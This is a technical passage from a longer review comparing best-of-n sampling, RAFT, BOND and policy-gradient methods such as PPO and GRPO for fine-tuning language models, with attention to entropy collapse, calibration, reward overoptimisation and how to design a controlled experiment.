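The backward part of BOND's objective requires a policy gradient. Sessa and colleagues show that its gradient is the same as that of KL-penalised RLHF, with the transformed reward described earlier and a β of 1/(n − 1). BOND avoids a policy gradient only when w is 0, which makes it ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n samples.

One experiment on summarising news articles compared mixture weights w of 0, 0.5 and 1, with n at 4, 8 and 16. The equal mixture did well on both the forward and backward divergences. Its summaries ranked about as high among the reference model's samples as those from backward training, and higher than those from forward training. All three versions would give the same result if they reached the best-of-n distribution, so fine-tuning on winners evidently fell short of it here.

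The practical version, J-BOND, works in small repeated steps. For each prompt, it draws one response from the model and two from an anchor, a slowly updated copy of the model. It fine-tunes the model on the better of the two anchor responses. It also gives the model's own response a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = −0.69, which equals ln 0.5, the logarithm of its rank.

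On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. Its reward also kept rising during training, because the anchor keeps moving and there is no fixed n. Ten complete rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. The stopping point therefore matters as much for calibration as n does in ordinary best-of-n. The comparison of reward with KL divergence doesn't show where confidence begins to exceed accuracy.

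### Learning only from successes

RAFT discards the failed responses, while policy-gradient methods use them to make such responses less likely. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT kept less entropy, although it might be expected to keep more because it is the gentler method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with known answers, sampling four responses to each of 1,024 problems per round. Their improved version of RAFT, RAFT++, corrects for sampling from a slightly older version of the model and clips large changes as PPO does.

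With both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, which learns from right and wrong responses. RAFT++ also moved away from the starting model faster and improved faster at first. Its progress slowed markedly after about 100 rounds, and GRPO eventually overtook it, though not by much. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, starting from 23.6% for Qwen and 13.1% for Llama, ended up as follows:

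| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative samples help prevent the distribution from collapsing. A plausible mechanism is that raising the probability of one correct solution takes probability from everything else, including other correct solutions, while lowering the probability of a wrong one gives some back to all the alternatives.

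GRPO and RAFT++ also differ when all four responses are right. Each response's reward then equals the group average, so GRPO makes no update, while RAFT++ trains on all four and keeps reinforcing whichever correct solutions it happened to sample. REINFORCE shows the same accidental drift when every answer earns the same reward. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy behaved better when they removed prompts with all-right or all-wrong responses from REINFORCE, which suggests that this drift matters. Negative samples may therefore explain only part of the difference in entropy between GRPO and RAFT++. A higher upper clipping limit also stabilised the entropy of RAFT++ and improved its later results, so part of its entropy loss is adjustable.

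An older comparison, in *Back to Basics* (2024), used reward models trained on human preferences. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues set out to show that PPO was needlessly complicated for RLHF. They tested it against REINFORCE, RAFT and RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt. They used Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and Pythia and Llama models for conversations. GPT-4 judged the results. The length and diversity figures below are for the Llama conversations, and diversity is a score for distinct two-word sequences.

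| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, Llama conversations | Average length in tokens | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 64.1% | 60.6 | 0.43 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 63.3% | 62.4 | 0.43 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 55.3% | 47.2 | 0.50 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 32.0% | 16.5 | 0.60 |

PPO's replies were about a quarter as long as RAFT's, which may help explain why its text seems the most varied, since short replies leave less room for repetition. RAFT and RLOO are fairer to compare because their replies are similar in length, and their diversity scores are identical. Those scores are compatible with the faster loss of entropy under RAFT++, because they probably don't measure how much replies to the same prompt would vary. Ahmadian and colleagues generally used greedy decoding for evaluation, which gives one fixed reply per prompt.

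They also found that a KL penalty restrains RAFT poorly. Under stronger penalties, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and still moved further from the reference model. In RAFT, the penalty can change which response is selected, but it doesn't reduce how strongly the model trains on that response. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward of every response, so the penalty affects the size and direction of each update. RAFT was also more sensitive to random noise in the reward, since noise can make the wrong response score highest.

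These results are dated as evidence about PPO in general and may depend heavily on tuning. The 32% win rate and 16-token replies suggest that the PPO run went badly. In the later experiments on maths, PPO and ordinary RAFT performed almost equally well.

### The case of text-davinci-002

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the model in Conjecture's post on mode collapse, is the best-known example of collapse after training on selected outputs. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it put much of its probability on 97. OpenAI had trained it with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, without a policy gradient, but it was widely taken to be an RLHF model until OpenAI revealed this.

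In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both. On two prompts that asked for a random number in conversation, text-davinci-002 showed mode collapse and text-davinci-003 did not. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty might explain the difference.

This initially looks like strong evidence against blaming policy gradients. The theory of log loss doesn't rule out such a collapse, because it guarantees calibration only on the kind of data used in training. Probably few of the rated samples were random numbers, and if most of those gave the same number, the model would have learned to repeat it.

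But the comparison used only a handful of prompts. On two others, which imitated a Python session and a shell command, no model consistently had the lowest entropy. OpenAI's interface also didn't return the probabilities of all the possible numbers, so some of the entropies were only estimates with an upper limit. OpenAI disclosed too little about how it trained either model to show that the loss function was the important difference. The models could also have differed in their prompts, the amount of training and the quality of the samples.

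The origin of the samples is also a problem. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning and already favoured certain numbers, fine-tuning would merely have copied that bias. The Conjecture researchers answered that text-davinci-003 does not show this bias, so RLHF samples are an unlikely source of it. However, OpenAI's earlier models may have behaved differently.

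People who used the models for writing often had the opposite impression. One user who wrote poetry with both found that text-davinci-003 kept returning to the same sentimental style and gave him no usable Japanese waka, while text-davinci-002 switched subjects and forms easily. Both observations may be correct, because a model can spread its probability over a hundred integers and still write every poem in the same way.

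## Comparing both methods against the same reward

text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differed in too many ways to tell why only one of them collapsed. A controlled experiment would apply best-of-n and PPO to the same reference model, with the same reward model, and measure calibration under each method. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Kirk and colleagues ran both methods but measured quality and diversity, and Leng and colleagues measured calibration but only for trained models.

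Lovén and colleagues made the closest measurement for best-of-n. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and coding, and drew pools of 32 replies per task. They calculated each reply's confidence from its token probabilities because, when they had used stated confidence, it was 100% in 93% of the selected replies. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

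Single samples were very poorly calibrated, scoring about 0.55 (lower is better). Best-of-32 halved this to 0.27 when the selection score rewarded only a match between confidence and correctness. Adding a large bonus for confidence above a threshold made the result 41% worse. Both selectors used the answer key, which a reward model doesn't have. A control that ignored the key and favoured extreme confidence scored 0.60, slightly worse than no selection. Selection can therefore improve or harm calibration, depending on what the selection score rewards. The experiment had no learned reward model and no reinforcement-learning arm.

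### What to hold fixed

Both methods should start from the same supervised fine-tuned model, use the same reward model, and answer the same prompts at the same sampling temperature, most naturally 1.

The starting model needs tuning before the comparison. In *WebGPT*, the gap between the starting model and the reinforcement-learning model looked much larger until the researchers tuned the starting model's training length and sampling temperature. After tuning, people preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time, and they preferred best-of-64 answers to the starting model's 68% of the time.

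*WebGPT* also shows that sharing a reward model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Its reward model was trained mainly on answers from the starting model and from best-of-n, so it may have been harder to exploit with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. A reward model can also suit one method better than the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but not always for policy gradients. It would be sensible to repeat the experiment with at least two reward models.

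*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on correct samples. It is a good template for the rest of the design, although it doesn't measure calibration. Both methods used the same prompts and answer checker, and on two of the three prompt sets they used the same number of sampled responses, 19,200. Chaudhry ran three seeds per arm and registered his main hypotheses before training. He tried nine settings for each fine-tuning arm and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of the baseline couldn't explain GRPO's lead of 8 to 11 percentage points.

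Two of his findings would matter for calibration. GRPO made responses longer, so more of them hit the length limit and counted as wrong. Rewarding responses just for stating an explicit answer raised the accuracy of sampled responses from 42.5% to 60.3%, although greedy accuracy fell slightly. If one arm produces more replies with no readable answer, its samples will agree less often for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty about the answer. Researchers should report those replies separately.

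### Three ways to match the amount of optimisation

Even with all this fixed, researchers have to choose which n to compare with which PPO checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives strong reasons not to match them on KL divergence from the reference model, though that is the obvious choice.

They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised the same supervised model against a proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n, and checked the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

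best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

PPO: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and it also reached a far higher divergence before the score began to fall. Best-of-n searches close to the reference model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare amounts of optimisation across methods.

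The two methods' divergence ranges barely overlap in practice. Best-of-16 has a divergence of at most about 1.84 nats, and even best-of-60,000 reaches only about 10. Matching a PPO model at 20 nats would take an n of about 1.3 billion. An early PPO checkpoint at 1.84 nats would probably have gained much less reward than best-of-16, and its calibration might look good only because training had hardly started.

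The extra divergence may come from PPO's training process rather than from its target distribution. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) optimised against proxies by best-of-n and by tilting the reference distribution directly, and one scaling law fitted both well. The true reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence, up to a limit set by the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data. Under their theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, or 1.92 for best-of-16. With a perfect reward model, best-of-16 would gain 1.77, close to the maximum for its divergence. However, they didn't test PPO, the same law can fit two methods with different constants, and their experiments used different models from Gao's.

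Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward works better. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although PPO at first had a lower gold score for the same proxy score and later reached a higher peak. For calibration, this comparison shows how much calibration each method loses to reach the same proxy reward. Equal average rewards can still hide differences between prompts, because best-of-n depends only on how responses are ranked, while PPO also depends on the size of the reward differences.

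A developer choosing a product would rather compare the methods at equal true quality, measured by accuracy or human preference, for example. But the gold score rises and then falls as optimisation increases, so two very different amounts of optimisation can give the same quality. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for instance, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score of about 0.6 for both n = 6 and n = 25. Best-of-25 has moved more than twice as far from the reference model in KL divergence and could be much more overconfident. Researchers should therefore plot calibration across the whole range of n and training steps, and mark the matched points on the curves.

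Measuring true quality also requires a judge that was not used in the selection. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show that reusing the scores that picked the winner can overstate its expected reward, because selection favours scores that may be high partly by luck. One fresh score of the winner is enough to remove this bias.

### Estimating best-of-n from one pool of samples

Measuring answer-level calibration directly would take n reference samples for every best-of-n reply. *WebGPT* describes a cheaper way. The software draws a pool of M responses to a question, scores them all, and works out how often each would win if it picked n of them at random. The response ranked k-th from the top wins when it is among the n and the other n − 1 all come from the M − k responses below it. Without ties, that has probability

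w_k = C(M − k, n − 1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Any n responses from the pool are themselves n independent samples from the reference model, so these weights give an unbiased estimate of how often best-of-n returns each answer. If some scores are tied, the tied responses share their combined weight equally.

For M = 8 and n = 4 there are 70 possible selections. The top response wins 35 of them, and the next four win 20, 10, 4 and 1. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the pool looks like this:

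| Rank by reward | Answer | Weight under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lyon | 0.500 |
| 2 | Paris | 0.286 |
| 3 | Paris | 0.143 |
| 4 | Paris | 0.057 |
| 5 | Lyon | 0.014 |
| 6 | Paris | 0 |
| 7 | Lyon | 0 |
| 8 | Paris | 0 |

Paris is the answer in five of the eight samples, so the reference model's estimated confidence in Paris is 62.5%. The weights sum to 0.514 for Lyon and 0.486 for Paris, so best-of-4 has an estimated confidence of 51% in Lyon, and its most common answer is wrong. Repeating this for every question gives the confidences and outcomes for a calibration plot, and the same pool can be used for every n up to M.

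For large pools, it is easier to start from w₁ = n/M and multiply each weight wₖ by (M − k − n + 1)/(M − k) to get wₖ₊₁. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar rearrangement that avoids very large binomial coefficients.

The pool needs to be much larger than eight, because swapping the top two responses in the table would raise the estimate for Paris from 49% to 70%. When answers are unrelated to rewards, the weighted estimate from M = 8 and n = 4 is only as precise as an average of 2.8 independent best-of-4 replies. With M = 400 and n = 16, it is as precise as an average of nearly 50 independent best-of-16 replies, which would take about 800 samples to generate separately. An experiment with 2,000 questions would then need 800,000 scored responses, which is feasible if the answers are short.

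As n grows, best-of-n takes more of its winners from the reference model's highest-scoring responses. The top tenth supplies 34% of winners at n = 4 and 81% at n = 16. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the true reward under best-of-n is a weighted average of the true reward at each score rank, so it can decline with n only if true reward falls among the highest-scoring responses. In their tests on several kinds of checkable problems, such declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. A calibration experiment should therefore include some coding problems and more than one value of n.

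### Arms that separate the causes

Comparing only best-of-n with PPO would leave several explanations open, because the two methods have different target distributions and only one changes the weights. More arms can separate these differences:

| Arm | Target distribution | Weights change? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | None | No | The starting calibration |
| Best-of-n, several n | Best-of-n distribution | No | The effect of selection |
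| Exact rejection sampling | Reward-tilted optimum | No | The effect of the reward in PPO's own objective |
| PPO, several checkpoints | Reward-tilted optimum | Yes | The effect of policy-gradient training |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs | Best-of-n distribution | Yes | The effect of changing weights without a policy gradient |

Exact rejection sampling is the most informative arm and the hardest to run. At the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used for PPO, a response 2 points below the maximum reward has about a 4 in 10¹⁸ chance of being accepted. A neural reward model also has no known maximum score, so researchers would have to use a high estimate, and the method stops being exact if a response scores above it.

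Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems. If the only permitted responses are the letters A to D, each question has four probabilities and four rewards, and one can calculate both the best-of-n distribution and the tilted optimum exactly. This version needs almost no compute beyond the PPO run, so it would be a good place to start. However, reward models learn from full replies and may score a bare letter oddly.

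The exact calculation also lets researchers match PPO to the tilted optimum better, by finding the β at which the optimum earns the same average reward as a given PPO checkpoint. Of all distributions with that average reward, the tilted optimum has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, because one with a smaller divergence would do better on the objective that the optimum maximises. Any calibration that the PPO model loses beyond what the tilted optimum loses was therefore not required to reach that reward.

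The comparison should use two sets of questions. On the first, the reward model scores the responses for both selection and training. The second contains exam questions that it never scores. Arms that don't change the weights have exactly the reference model's letter probabilities on the exam questions, so only PPO and fine-tuning need testing there. PPO should also be tested on new questions of the first kind, to check that it hasn't just memorised the training prompts.

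A PPO run with random rewards would be a useful further control, because it would show how much calibration a model loses from noisy updates alone. When Chaudhry ran GRPO with random rewards, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, though with only one seed.

For the arms with token probabilities, researchers should measure calibration before and after refitting a single temperature on separate questions. The exact calculation on multiple-choice questions lets them do the same for best-of-n and the tilted optimum.

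### How to read the results

Suppose that on scored questions the reference model's average confidence is 1 point above its accuracy. At the same average reward, the gap is 6 points for the tilted optimum and 10 for PPO. The reward then accounts for 5 points of the increase, and PPO's training process for the other 4. If the gap were 6 points for best-of-n and 7 for a model fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs, changing the weights without a policy gradient would add about 1 point. The remaining 3 points or so would be due to something specific to PPO, though these effects may not add up exactly.

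Other patterns would point to different causes:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n, the tilted optimum and PPO are about equally overconfident on scored questions | The reward favours answers without regard to their truth, so replacing PPO wouldn't help |
| The tilted optimum stays calibrated but PPO doesn't | PPO's training process causes the loss |
| PPO and the fine-tuned model both lose calibration on unscored questions | Updating shared weights causes the loss, with or without a policy gradient |
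| Only PPO loses calibration on unscored questions | Policy-gradient updates spread further than fine-tuning does |
| PPO with random rewards also becomes overconfident | Noise in the updates is enough to narrow the distribution |

The PPO checkpoints help explain the second pattern. If PPO's excess overconfidence shrinks as training continues, it arose because the early model was still far from its target. If the excess grows, training is changing the model in ways that the reward doesn't require. The theory also allows PPO to be better calibrated than the tilted optimum at the same reward, in which case its departures from the optimum help preserve calibration.

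If a single refitted temperature restores the PPO model's calibration on every subject, training mostly sharpened the model's original probabilities. Best-of-n could fail this test even if it lost no information, because correcting its distortion requires a different temperature for each question.

The AUC is a useful further check because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO raised the probabilities a Llama model gave to its responses and narrowed the average gap between correct and incorrect ones, which the paper interprets as growing miscalibration. But the gap would also narrow if both sets of probabilities clustered near 1 while keeping their order, and then the AUC wouldn't fall.

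### Statistical traps

Binned ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. In a bin of 20 answers given at 70% confidence, accuracy typically differs from 70% by about 8 percentage points. With 200 answers the typical difference is 2.6 points, and with 2,000 it is 0.8.

This bias can differ between the arms. A model whose confidence varies widely spreads its answers over many small bins, while one that gives nearly every answer the same confidence puts most of them in one large bin. With 2,000 questions and perfect calibration, the first might have an ECE of 0.026 and the second 0.008. PPO could then seem to improve calibration just by making confidence more uniform. Researchers can check for this by simulating outcomes in which each answer is correct with probability equal to the model's confidence, then computing the ECE. Chance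 variation also affects the smoothed ECE that Nakkiran and colleagues used. The Brier score needs no bins, although it also changes with accuracy.

Estimates from small pools overstate confidence, and they do so more for best-of-n than for PPO. Suppose two answers are equally likely and the reward is unrelated to either. With eight equally weighted samples, the answer with the larger share averages 64%. With the best-of-4 weights for M = 8, it averages 75%, because the top response carries half the weight. An experimenter who drew eight responses from each model would therefore find best-of-n more overconfident than PPO even if their true distributions were identical, and would also underestimate the answer entropy of best-of-n.

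*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) traces this bias to using the same samples to choose the top answer and to measure its share. It suggests choosing the answer with one set of samples and measuring its share in another. For best-of-n, that means splitting the pool in two before calculating the weights. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) finds that 10 to 20 samples per question are enough for stable calibration estimates with ordinary sampling. Best-of-16 would need a pool of roughly 100 to 180 samples for the same precision.

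A rise in accuracy can also lower ECE without any fall in confidence, as happened with the Llama model on CommonsenseQA after ordinary PPO. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns of this effect in reinforcement learning and adds a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. That version separates overconfidence from underconfidence, but it also falls when accuracy rises. Researchers should therefore report average confidence and accuracy separately for every arm.

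Finally, small differences may not replicate. Chaudhry's accuracy figures moved by up to 2.3 percentage points when he evaluated the same trained model on a different machine. A difference of 1 or 2 points in ECE between PPO and best-of-n would be weak evidence without several training seeds and a question-by-question comparison.
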